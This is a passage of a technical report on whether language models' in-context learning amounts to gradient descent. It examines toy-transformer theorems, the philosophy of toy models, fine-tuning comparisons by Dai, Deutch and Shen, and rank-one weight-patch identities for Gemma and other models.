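The fourth premise often fails because the phrase "gradient descent" changes meaning. In the theorem, it means a step on a small linear model that exists only implicitly, while in the experiments of Shen and colleagues it means changing the weights of a real language model, or of a natural part of it. As Shen and colleagues point out, "in-context learning" is ambiguous too. Writing the two definitions side by side usually exposes such a gap, but the word "equivalent" needs more care.

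### Same outputs or same steps

Two procedures are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They are algorithmically equivalent if they also reach it by the same steps. Insertion sort and merge sort, two standard programs for putting a list in order, are functionally but not algorithmically equivalent. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort sorts small groups and then merges them into larger ones. Given the list 4, 3, 2, 1, they proceed as follows:

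| | Insertion sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| After step 1 | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| After step 2 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| After step 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | |

Insertion sort and merge sort return the same finished lists, so comparing those lists can't distinguish the programs. Comparing their running times can, because on a million shuffled items insertion sort makes about 250 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million. An intervention can also distinguish them. If someone swaps the first two items just before the last step, insertion sort returns 1, 3, 2, 4 and merge sort returns 1, 2, 4, 3.

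Researchers can intervene on a neural network in the same way. If a layer stores the error on each example and uses it for a gradient step, changing one stored error should change the prediction by an amount researchers can calculate in advance. Observing that change would be stronger evidence than the probes of Akyürek and colleagues could provide.

Shen and colleagues define "algorithmic equivalence" as requiring only equal outputs, which this report calls functional equivalence. That definition is enough for finding differences, which was their purpose, because procedures that give different outputs can't be taking the same steps. But equal outputs would not show whether the steps were the same. *The Illusion of Replacement* cites evidence that language models solved arithmetic problems with a collection of memorised heuristics instead of a general algorithm, so correct answers can be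 a poor guide to the method.

How alike two procedures' steps must be for them to count as the same algorithm depends on the level of detail. A linear attention layer with the constructed weights computes the same sums as a gradient step, but without explicitly forming the linear model's updated weights. One could reasonably call that the same algorithm or a different one. Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* discusses a similar case, comparing two programs for computing factorials. One keeps a running product, and the other postpones its multiplications until it has broken the problem down to the simplest case. A climate scientist whose model uses factorials doesn't need to know which program is running, but someone who wants to track the calculation midway does.

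Functional equivalence is likewise enough to predict a language model's answers. But claims that the model contains a mesa-optimiser, and predictions about the effect of editing its weights, depend on the steps the model takes to compute those answers.

The objection to the fifth premise is that even if a deployed model takes the right steps, they may contribute little to its performance. Suppose that adding examples to a prompt raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 90%, and that disabling every attention head that seems to perform gradient descent lowers it to 88%. Those heads would look responsible for only 2 of the 40 percentage points gained, though their true contribution could be larger if other parts of the network compensated for the loss. And if always giving the most common answer would score 85%, most of the improvement may come from the model learning which answer is most common.

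Theorems about toy transformers rarely establish how large an effect will be in a deployed model. Many describe behavior in a limit, such as infinitely long prompts, or the rate at which an error shrinks. Neither kind of result is enough to predict how accurate a real model will be on a prompt with eight examples.

### Toy models in the philosophy of science

Other sciences rely on models at least as unrealistic as a one-layer transformer. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, describe toy models as extremely simple and strongly idealised models of real phenomena. An idealisation can omit a feature of the real system, as when theorists drop the feed-forward network, or distort one, as when they assume unlimited numerical precision.

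What such a model can explain depends partly on whether it is based on a well-confirmed theory. One of their examples, a model of the Sun and a single planet, ignores every other body in the solar system, but Newtonian mechanics specifies how to add them and correct the orbit. The model can therefore provide what philosophers call a how-actually explanation, an approximately true account of why the planet moves as it does.

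Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation has no such theory behind it. Two kinds of agent live on a grid, and each moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours are its own kind. The grid soon becomes segregated, even if the agents would prefer mixed neighbourhoods. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that this is a how-possibly explanation. It shows that segregation can arise without strongly racist attitudes, but not that it arose this way in Chicago.

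Toy transformers resemble Schelling's model more than the planetary model. However, researchers know the exact architecture of many deployed models and can put the missing components back, which nobody can do for a city. But no established theory predicts what training will then produce. Von Oswald and colleagues found by experiment rather than calculation that a second layer leads to GD++.

Simon (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argues that such a theory is emerging and counts solvable idealised settings among the five bodies of work that point towards it. If so, the theory may eventually support toy transformers as Newtonian mechanics supports the planetary model. *Position* (2026), a paper on the role of ideas in machine learning research, more cautiously recommends treating theory as partial and idealised, and studying trained models directly.

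Reutlinger and colleagues consider two other ways to read an idealised model as literally true. The first is to read each omission as a claim that the omitted factor makes no difference. This claim is false for the one-layer theorem, because depth and softmax both change what the trained network does. The second is to read the model as a description of what something tends to do when nothing interferes. A linear attention layer may well tend to perform a gradient step, but to apply this to a full network, we would need to know how that tendency combines with the effects of everything else in the network, and no general rule exists for that.

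Establishing more than a possibility requires knowledge of the target, which creates a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To justify extrapolating from rats to humans, researchers need to know that the relevant mechanism is the same in both, but if they already knew the mechanism in humans, they wouldn't need the rats. Steel describes the problem in *Across the Boundaries*, a book about extrapolation in biology and the social sciences. Trott reviews the book in detail in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

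Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of a process where a difference is likely and would change the conclusion. Aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds, cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice, and testing them on people would be unethical. Researchers compared how the three species break the poisons down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice neutralised the poisons very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore treat the rat as a better model for humans than the mouse without tracing the whole process in a living person.

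Reiss (2017) explains that the circle arises when the target is less accessible than the model. It takes a different form for language models, because researchers can read every weight of an openly released model and run almost any experiment on it, so they can often test a conclusion directly. A theorem is still useful, because a network with billions of weights is hard to understand even when all of them can be read, and researchers can use the theorem to decide what to look for. Without the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, nobody would have had a reason to check whether certain products of attention matrices match a gradient step. Closed models are a harder case, because outsiders can't inspect them and have to hope that they resemble the open ones.

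Even two language models may match in some respects and differ in others. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five such respects: what a mechanism does, when it develops during pretraining, where it sits in the network, how it interacts with other components, and which structures in the weights implement it. Trott found that attention to the immediately preceding token developed at strikingly consistent times across models, but its position in the network was less consistent. Anyone extrapolating from a toy transformer to a language model should therefore specify which of these respects they expect to match.

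Sullivan uses "link uncertainty" to mean a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target. On this view, Schelling's model didn't explain any actual segregation until researchers tested it many years later and found limited evidence that individual preferences were a real cause. Knowing more about how the model worked wouldn't have reduced this uncertainty.

Sullivan supports this by comparing two equally opaque neural networks. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The other guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, and its creators presented it as support for a theory about hormones before birth. It doesn't support that theory, because it relied partly on grooming and on how people pose. Unlike the skin cancer network,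 toy transformers can be understood completely, but their link to deployed models is weak. Another theorem about a toy model makes it easier to understand without strengthening that link.

Toy models are useful even without a strong link to deployed models. Constructing one transformer that learns from its prompt by gradient descent refutes the claim that no transformer could, and this refutation doesn't rely on the last three premises. *Talk about toy models*, a paper on a simple model from statistical physics, goes further, arguing that toy models can serve important purposes without representing anything.

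Toy models also help researchers build better models. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a model of income in which people who meet exchange all their money. A later version let them save some of it and matched real income distributions more closely. They also point out that making a model more realistic can make it harder to understand. A model of youth unemployment in Stockholm had 87,924 agents, with characteristics based on demographic data, and was probably too complicated for anyone to grasp as a whole. Putting every missing component back into a toy transformer would also make it too complicated to grasp.

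*the pea the mouse and the llm*, a forum post in defence of small networks, calls them "the first proper laboratory of the field" but accepts that some mechanisms may appear only at scale. Results from small networks can be useful even when they don't carry over to larger ones. Zhang and colleagues proved that their linear layer does poorly on unusual inputs, which led them to test larger transformers for the same weakness.

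## Whether pretrained models learn in context by gradient descent

The theorems about linear attention describe small networks trained on regression problems. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar claim about language models pretrained on text. It proposes that these models implicitly perform gradient descent, so that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on examples of a task, which changes its weights. On this view, putting 32 labelled film reviews in a prompt has much the same effect as training the model on those reviews. The paper supports this with an algebraic argument and experiments on two GPT models.

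### Attention rewritten as a weight update

Gradient descent on a linear layer adds one term to its weights for each example, an error signal $e_i$ times the input $x_i$. For a new input $q$, the trained layer computes

$$(W_0+\Delta W)\,q \;=\; W_0\,q+\sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top q)$$

The sum has the form of linear attention, with the inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues run this argument backwards. They drop the softmax and the scaling factor from an attention head, then split its output into a part that comes from the query text and a part that comes from the examples:

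$$W_{\text{zero}}\,q+\sum_i (W_Vx_i)\,(W_Kx_i)^\top q \;=\; (W_{\text{zero}}+\Delta W)\,q$$

Here the $x_i$ are the vectors of the example tokens, and $W_{\text{zero}}$ is the matrix the head would compute from a prompt without examples. The examples affect the head in the same way as a change to its weights. Dai and colleagues call the values $W_Vx_i$ "meta-gradients".

The algebra is correct, but calling the values gradients assumes what needs to be shown. In the first equation, $e_i$ measures how wrong the layer's output was. In the second, $W_Vx_i$ is the value matrix's output, which needn't be the error of any prediction or the gradient of any loss. Von Oswald and colleagues avoided this by choosing a value matrix that makes each value a prediction error. A head with random weights satisfies the second equation too, so the equation can't show that GPT learned to do gradient descent.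 Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that standard attention, with its softmax, may work in a more complex way. Their claim about GPT therefore depends on the experiments.

### The comparison with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues tested models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights on six text classification datasets, most of them about sentiment. They put up to 32 labelled examples in the prompt and, separately, fine-tuned each model on the same examples. To make the fine-tuning as similar as possible to the process they hypothesized, they changed only the key and value matrices and went through the examples once, one at a time, in the order of the prompt. They then compared how the two procedures changed the model's behaviour relative to a prompt with no examples.

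| Measure, averaged over six datasets | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also made | 86% | 89% | none |
| Similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.19 | 0.23 | about 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention weights within the query text | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 and 0.36 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the example tokens | 0.19 | 0.21 | about 0 for random weights |

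Prompting was so accurate that the high percentages in the first row were likely anyway. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. These totals imply that prompting corrected at least three quarters of the model's original mistakes, regardless of which ones fine-tuning corrected. The measure also leaves out the answers that prompting got right and fine-tuning got wrong. Prompting was more accurate in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and its lead of almost 19 percentage points on SST-2 would be impossible if the two procedures were functionally equivalent.

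The other rows show a real but weak resemblance. Identical changes would have a similarity of 1, and 0.2 corresponds to an angle of nearly 80 degrees. Dai and colleagues took a similarity of 0.2 as support because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be far less similar, but random directions may not be the right comparison.

### Untrained models as a baseline

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-weight model and found faults in two of the measures. In the measure of changes in attention output, Dai and colleagues had scaled each output vector to length one before subtracting, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output is $z$, and two unrelated random changes $r$ and $r'$ each make it twice as long. After scaling, the changes point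 along $r - z$ and $r' - z$. Because both contain $-z$, their similarity is 1/4, which is higher than the averages in the table. When Deutch and colleagues subtracted first, the average in their own replication fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

The measure of attention weights had a simpler fault. It compared the weights themselves, so two procedures that both barely changed them would look alike. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes instead.

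They then calculated both corrected measures for networks that had never been trained. One had random weights throughout. Another had random weights except for the pretrained model's embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens and positions) and its normalisation layers. Averaging their results over five datasets gives:

| Network | Changes in attention output | Changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
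| Pretrained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random weights | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Random weights, pretrained embeddings | 0.12 | 0.10 |

An untrained network can't learn from examples in its prompt, so any similarity between the effects of prompting and fine-tuning it can't come from a learned form of gradient descent. But prompting and fine-tuning feed the same text through the same architecture, and in both cases the effect of an example passes through the same key and value matrices. Random vectors share none of this, so they are too easy a baseline to beat.

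For attention outputs, the pretrained model scored no higher than the untrained ones. For attention weights, the evidence is mixed, because the pretrained model scored highest on three of the five datasets, including one where the scores were 0.31 to 0.05. Deutch and colleagues write that untrained models score "at least as good" as trained ones, which is too strong a claim for attention weights. Their result removes most of the evidence that GPT learns in context by gradient descent, but it doesn't show that GPT does something else. As they point out, the measures test for a gradient step on the model in every layer, so they could miss one that happens in only a few layers.

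### The direction of information flow

Deutch and colleagues also raise an objection that doesn't rely on measurements. When a transformer processes a prompt, the change in layer 5 can depend only on layers 1 to 4. When someone fine-tunes the same model, the training procedure works backwards from the error at the final output, so the change to layer 5 also depends on every layer after it. A single pass through the network doesn't have that information when it reaches layer 5, and could at best approximate it.

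They tried a version of gradient descent without this mismatch. It converts each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token, calculates the error in that prediction and updates only that layer. For attention outputs, its average similarity to in-context learning was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for ordinary fine-tuning. For attention weights, it was 0.34, compared with 0.27. These scores are still low, and some of the improvement may come from the new procedure's larger updates.

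The objection applies to gradient descent on the language model itself, but not to the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. Their gradient step updates a small linear model and needs only the examples and that model's errors.

### Sparse weights and the order of examples

Shen and colleagues tested the stronger of their two hypotheses, that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for every pretrained model and every well-defined task. One of their arguments against it is that the key and query matrices in the theoretical construction would be more than 99.99% zeros, unlike LLaMA's.

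The number of zeros in a matrix depends on the coordinates used to describe the vectors. Take tokens with two entries, an input and an output, and rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees. The constructed key matrix changes as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The rotation leaves none of the matrix's four entries at zero, where three were before, but a network that uses the new coordinates throughout computes the same thing. There is no reason to expect pretraining to settle on the theorist's coordinates. A better test would use a property that the rotation doesn't change, such as the matrix's rank, which is 1 in both versions.

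Shen and colleagues also observed that the weights of GPT-J, another open model, kept changing late in pretraining while its in-context accuracy stayed nearly the same. They conclude that a proof about one setting of the weights isn't enough. I agree, but many settings can perform the same computation, so the observation isn't evidence against learning in context by gradient descent.

Shen and colleagues' argument from the order of examples is better. Full-batch gradient descent averages over all the examples before each update, so their order makes no difference, but language models are sensitive to order. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news articles with topic labels in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied much more than those of fine-tuned models.

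This rules out full-batch descent on the whole prompt as an exact description, but it is weaker evidence against updates made one example at a time. If a linear model starts with a weight of 0 and trains with a step size of 0.2 on (1, 2) and then (2, 2), its weight ends at 0.88. In the opposite order it ends at 1.04, while a full-batch step gives 0.6 either way. As Deutch and colleagues note, Dai and colleagues had already fine-tuned sequentially, so Dai and colleagues' version of the claim predicts some sensitivity to order. A GPT-style transformer would also become sensitive to order if it stacked several gradient steps, because each example's vector can use information from earlier examples but not later ones.

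Shen and colleagues tested two sequential methods, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and found both less sensitive than in-context learning. However, they trained for 200 passes through the examples, measured every 20 passes, and found that sensitivity fell as training continued. The single pass that Dai and colleagues proposed would probably have been more sensitive than anything measured in these tests.

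### Fine-tuning LLaMA on the same examples

In their most direct test, Shen and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B's answers after prompting with its answers after fine-tuning on the same one to eight examples, using four datasets. Besides accuracy, they measured how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two procedures had in common, and how closely the probabilities of those shared tokens agreed. Fine-tuning differed from prompting on all three measures. The gap was similar in a model with 1.5 billion weights and in LLaMA, which has 7 billion.

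Fine-tuning also needed far more data:

| Dataset | Accuracy, 8 examples | Accuracy, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 42% | 69% |
| CB (inference) | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 49% | 75% |
| RTE (inference) | 36% | 65% |

With 512 examples, fine-tuning became roughly as accurate as prompting with a few. The scores for eight examples are strikingly low. Guessing between RTE's two labels would score about 50%, but a model can do worse because Shen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the right label was the most probable token in the entire vocabulary. They recognise that making two hundred passes over eight examples also risks overfitting, whereas the theorems cover only one or a few steps.

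Shen and colleagues also found little overlap in probable tokens between most pairs of models fine-tuned at different learning rates or for different lengths of time. Two procedures that are both gradient descent can therefore fail this test too. The low overlap between prompting and fine-tuning shows that prompting doesn't match these particular runs. This refutes a universal equivalence but doesn't rule out gradient descent in general.

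Shen and colleagues also tried to test whether the large model contains a small one. They fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, either near the end of LLaMA or in the middle, and found similar gaps. This tests the theory only loosely, because nobody knows which of LLaMA's weights, if any, would correspond to the theorem's implicit linear model. They acknowledge that they couldn't search every possible subset of weights.

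Later comparisons make it harder to treat in-context learning and fine-tuning as the same kind of learning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models artificial languages, made of strings of symbols generated by invented grammars. They tested whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. The two procedures did equally well on related languages, but this time fine-tuning usually did better on new strings from the same language. A likely reason is that pretraining had taught the models about sentiment and news topics, which prompting can draw on, but nothing about these grammars. The two procedures gave strings similar probabilities when the models had partly learned the language, but these probabilities diverged as the models improved. In-context learning also depended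 on which symbols the language used, whereas fine-tuning hardly did.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information in context and through finetuning, and found that in-context learning often generalised more flexibly. The advantage thus depends on the task and on what the test measures, which is hard to reconcile with the two methods sharing a single underlying procedure.

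### Regression by pretrained models

None of these tests used numerical regression, the task that the theorems are about. Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave it to 12 pretrained language models as plain text. A typical prompt listed 50 examples with their features and outputs, then asked for the next output and nothing else. On a linear problem with three inputs, only one of which mattered, the average errors were:

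| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Models trained on text show an ability that theorists had studied in specially trained networks. They also handled curved functions. On a new function that combined a straight line with two waves, eight of the ten best methods were language models, but the language models struggled with functions generated by random neural networks.

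These results are strong evidence of what the models can do but weak evidence of how they do it. They do count against the simplest theory, that the models take a single gradient step. According to the formula of Mahankali and colleagues, the best single step on 50 examples with three inputs would leave about 7% of the squared error. For the slopes that Vacareanu and colleagues used, which ranged from 0 to 100, the average error would be roughly 10, about 70 times that of Claude 3 Opus. Many gradient steps could explain the result, but so could any other method that reaches the least-squares answer.

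Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights on random functions for which the best possible predictor is Gaussian process regression. With enough examples, the models' errors approached those of this predictor. The models also did much better than copying the output of the nearest example, but that baseline is weak, because with the paper's stated signal and noise variances, both 0.001, always answering zero would do at least as well as copying. The comparison with the best predictor is more informative, but it doesn't show what steps the models take to make their predictions.

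### Several mechanisms in one model

Studies of the internals of pretrained models have mostly found mechanisms other than regression. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) examined 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They averaged each attention head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then replaced the head's output with this average in a new prompt with shuffled labels, and measured how much this helped the model recover the correct answer. The heads with the largest effect are called function-vector heads, because their output represents the task in compact form. Disabling them reduced accuracy on 19 language tasks far more than disabling induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The difference grew with model size.

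Averaging a model's activations over many prompts for the same task preserves information about the task but loses the particular examples. If this average can restore the right answer, the examples must have served largely to show the model which task to do, whereas a gradient step would need the examples themselves. But the model could already do the tasks in such studies, like naming a country's capital, so this conclusion may not apply to a prompt full of unfamiliar numbers.

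Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found both task recognition and task learning in the same models, which included Llama, Qwen and Yi models with up to 34 billion weights. In task recognition, some heads move the model's internal vector towards the set of possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative". In task learning, other heads turn the vector towards the correct label for the current input. The researchers could disrupt each function fairly independently of the other. A gradient-descent theory might describe the task-learning heads, but it leaves out task recognition, which accounts for part of the benefit of giving examples.

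The best recent evidence for something like gradient descent comes from an effect first studied in people. After reading "gave a book to her", people and language models become more likely to use the same construction. The effect is stronger when the verb rarely appears in that construction. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) describes earlier work that interpreted this as a sign of error-driven learning, since a more surprising example produces a larger update. A Bayesian learner would also update more after a surprising example, so the pattern doesn't distinguish gradient descent from Bayesian learning.

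Zhou and colleagues looked for the error signal inside Llama models. They extracted vectors from prompts containing example sentences and added them to the model's internal state while it processed a new sentence without those examples. The vectors reproduced the preference for the repeated construction and encoded how surprising the examples had been, but the model didn't use this information when choosing a construction. The full prompt may cause an update that these vectors fail to capture, so the result could be due to a limitation of the method or a flaw in the theory.

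Another rival to gradient descent is the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a query the most common label among the examples most similar to it. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared three language models with this method and with logistic regression, a simple classifier used to represent gradient descent. The language models agreed slightly more with the nearest-neighbour method, especially when the examples were relevant to the query. However, each prompt contained exactly the examples that the nearest-neighbour method used, so the method's answer was the most common label in the prompt. A model that simply favoured common labels would also tend to agree with it.

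In-context learning may not have a single mechanism. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences generated by random rules. When the training data contained few rules, the model memorised them and used the prompt to identify which one applied. When there were many, it estimated the rule from the prompt. With an intermediate number, it could first learn to estimate and later switch to memorising. Separate circuits carried out the different strategies. This is also a toy model, and it remains open whether pretraining on text produces the same division. But the result makes the stronger hypothesis of Shen and colleagues look unlikely, since even one small architecture learned different methods from different data.

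### Where the question stands

Little evidence still supports the claim that prompting a language model amounts to fine-tuning it. Prompting and fine-tuning differ in accuracy and in how they generalise, and most of the internal resemblance between them is present before training. The narrower claim, that some part of a pretrained model takes gradient steps on a small implicit model, is still open, because the experiments that failed to find such a computation were not well designed to detect it. Theorists are also still proposing alternatives, such as the Newton-type methods cited in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026).

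Numerical prompts are probably the best test, because pretrained models do well on them and each candidate algorithm makes exact predictions. Researchers could try the attack by Anwar and colleagues on a pretrained model and see which algorithm would give the same wrong answers. If one did, they could look for its intermediate quantities inside the network and alter them.

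## Identities that hold for any weights

The gradient-descent theorems require a transformer to have particular weights, and nobody has shown that a pretrained language model has them. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that holds for any weights and any prompt, and for softmax attention. They showed that a transformer block that processes a prompt gives exactly the same output as a block that sees only the last token but has different feed-forward weights. They argue that this may be why language models can learn from a prompt without training.

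Innocenti wrote in *In-Context Learning Demystified?* (2025) that the result "goes a long way towards understanding" in-context learning, and included an example. Given 2+3 = 10 and 4+2 = 12, ChatGPT answered that 2+8 should be 20, following the rule of doubling each sum. If the theorem explains this, the two examples acted like a change to ChatGPT's weights.

### The theorem and its proof

Because 6 × 3 = 9 × 2, changing an input from 2 to 3 has the same effect as keeping it at 2 and raising its multiplier from 6 to 9. The theorem extends this to vectors and matrices.

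Let $x$ be the query token, the one whose output we want, and let $C$ be the context, meaning the tokens before it. $A(C,x)$ is the attention layer's output for $x$ when the context is present, and $A(x)$ is its output when $x$ is the whole prompt. The feed-forward network starts by multiplying the attention output by a matrix $W$. $T_W$ stands for the whole block, for now without residual connections. If $A(x)$ isn't zero, then

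$$T_W(C,x)=T_{W+\Delta W}(x),\qquad \Delta W=\frac{W\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)\,A(x)^\top}{\|A(x)\|^2}$$

The attention output affects the rest of the block only through its product with $W$, so the proof just has to show that this product is the same on both sides. Since $A(x)^\top A(x)=\|A(x)\|^2$,

$$\begin{aligned}(W+\Delta W)\,A(x)&=W A(x)+\frac{W\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)\,A(x)^\top A(x)}{\|A(x)\|^2}\\&=W A(x)+W\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)\\&=W A(C,x)\end{aligned}$$

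The change $\Delta W$, or patch, is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Everything it adds to an output is a multiple of that column vector. A similar formula removes only part of the context, such as a user's question, and keeps the reply so far.

For example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Suppose that the attention output is (1, 0) without the context and (1, 1) with it. The context adds (0, 1), so

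$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by (1, 0) gives (1, 1), as if the context were still there.

Many other patches would also work. Changing the second column of $\Delta W$ to 5 and −3 makes no difference for this token, because that column only multiplies the token's zero. The formula gives the patch with the smallest sum of squared entries. That is a sensible convention, but the block's behaviour can't show that it is the right choice, because the block never changes its weights.

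Dherin and colleagues point out that ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, also makes rank-one changes to feed-forward matrices. They suggest that low-rank matrices may be central to how these models organise information. The theorem gives little support for this, because the smallest matrix that sends one given vector to another always has rank one, whatever the vectors represent.

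### A new patch for every token

Suppose a second token's attention output without the context is (0, 1). The patched matrix sends (0, 1) to (0, 1), as $W$ did. If the context would have changed this token's attention output to (1, 1), the patch captures none of the change. The right patch for this token has its 1 in the top right corner instead of the bottom left. For a token between the two, with an attention output of (0.6, 0.8), the first patched matrix gives (0.6, 1.4), whether or not the context would have had that effect.

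The rank-one patch for one query may be useless for the next. Ordinary learning, such as fine-tuning, instead produces one set of weights for all later inputs. The gradient step in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues also gives the same implicit linear model for every query.

Dherin and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and colleagues that a linear attention layer can't absorb a prompt exactly into its existing weights. They contrast it with their own result that a feed-forward network can, but note the drawback that the patch depends on the query.

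Computing the patch also requires $A(C,x)$, which means running the attention layer on the full prompt first. The patch then reproduces a result the layer has already computed.

### Gemma, Llama and other modern models

In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the feed-forward network through a residual connection. In the example, the patched block would add (1, 0) at the end, but the original block adds (1, 1). Dherin and colleagues supply the missing (0, 1) by changing the bias, a fixed vector that the feed-forward network adds to its output. Unlike the matrix patch, the new bias shifts the output for every token.

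Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, noticed that the original treatment of residual connections didn't quite match a standard transformer. It left the token's own vector out of the feed-forward network's input. They corrected this, added layer normalisation, and extended the theorem to every position in the prompt and every block. Their general formula is

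$$\Delta W=\frac{W(g-f)\,f^\top}{\|f\|^2}$$

where $g$ and $f$ are the vectors that reach the feed-forward network with and without the context.

The formula works for any two vectors, provided $f$ isn't zero, and the extension to all positions relies on this. The patched block receives only the query token, yet with a suitable patch it gives the output that the original block gave for a different token elsewhere in the prompt. The patch makes up for both the difference between the two tokens and the missing context. The same algebra could be used to patch a block so that its output for "Tuesday" equals its output for "cheese", but that would be a poor reason to conclude that the block had learned something about cheese.

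Innocenti and Achour checked their formulas on five-block transformers trained on linear regression, and left language models to future work. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, took that step. They started with Gemma, Google's family of open models, which differs from the original transformer in three relevant ways:

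- It has no bias to change.
- Two matrices receive the feed-forward network's input, where the original design has one.
- A normalisation step rescales the network's output to a standard size and then multiplies each entry by a learned number.

Goldwaser and colleagues apply the rank-one formula to both matrices, then adjust the learned multipliers to make up for the residual connection. If an entry of the rescaled output is 2 and the block needs an extra 1 there, they raise the multiplier for that entry by 0.5. This adjustment fails if the entry is zero.

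More generally, they prove that an exact patch exists if a block has two properties. Some change to its weights must be able to cancel any change in the feed-forward network's input, and some change must be able to shift the network's output by any amount. Most current designs have both properties, though they need different changes to the output:

| Design | How the patch shifts the output |
|---|---|
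| Original transformer | Changes the final bias |
| Llama | Makes a rank-one change to the last feed-forward matrix |
| Gemma | Changes the multipliers in the final normalisation |
| Mixtral, which sends each token to a few of its "expert" networks | Changes every active expert |
| GPT-J, which runs attention and the feed-forward network side by side | Changes the feed-forward network's output weights |

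An exact patch may not exist if a block ends with a normalisation like Gemma's but has fixed multipliers. The feed-forward network's output then has a maximum length, but the shift it must make up for can be any length. Goldwaser and colleagues say that no real model has this design.

Within a GPT-J block, the feed-forward network never receives the attention output, so the context can't affect what the network does there. A patch to the network still reproduces the context's effect on the block exactly, even though the network played no part in producing that effect.

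For a deep model, Goldwaser and colleagues first run the unpatched model on the full prompt and record every block's output. They then patch one block at a time. Once the first patched block gives its original output, the second receives its original input, and so on up to the last.

They tested this on a version of Gemma 3 with a billion weights, using five short writing prompts, one of which asked for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. For each generated token, they calculated new patches that also absorbed the tokens generated so far. With numbers stored in 32 bits, the patched model without the prompt chose the same token as the original model every time. In a common 16-bit format, agreement fell to 87.5% because the method divides by entries that can be close to zero. A more stable version of the calculation restored it to 100%. For Falcon-7B, an open model from another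 developer, agreement was 100% in both formats.

These tests show that the identity still holds at the limited precision of real models, and many theorems about toy transformers lack such evidence. The tests can't show that the models learn by updating weights, because the algebra guarantees a match either way. Goldwaser and colleagues also say that the possibility of compressing a context into weights doesn't imply that the transformer runs such a learning algorithm.

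The identity also cannot show where in the network learning happens. In principle, a patch to the last block alone could reproduce the effect of the whole context. Goldwaser and colleagues found that this caused numerical errors, but that patching a few late blocks was accurate enough. The same behaviour is therefore equivalent to either small changes throughout the model or changes to a few blocks near the end.

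### An identity that random networks satisfy

Dherin and colleagues state that their result holds even at initialisation, when the weights are still random. It therefore can't explain why ChatGPT, unlike an untrained network, can work out a hidden rule from examples. If ChatGPT had wrongly answered 17 to Innocenti's question, an equally exact patch would have reproduced that answer.

Their claim about gradient descent has the same weakness. They add the context tokens one at a time, which gives a sequence of patched matrices $W_0, W_1, W_2$ and so on, and they show that each step is a step of gradient descent:

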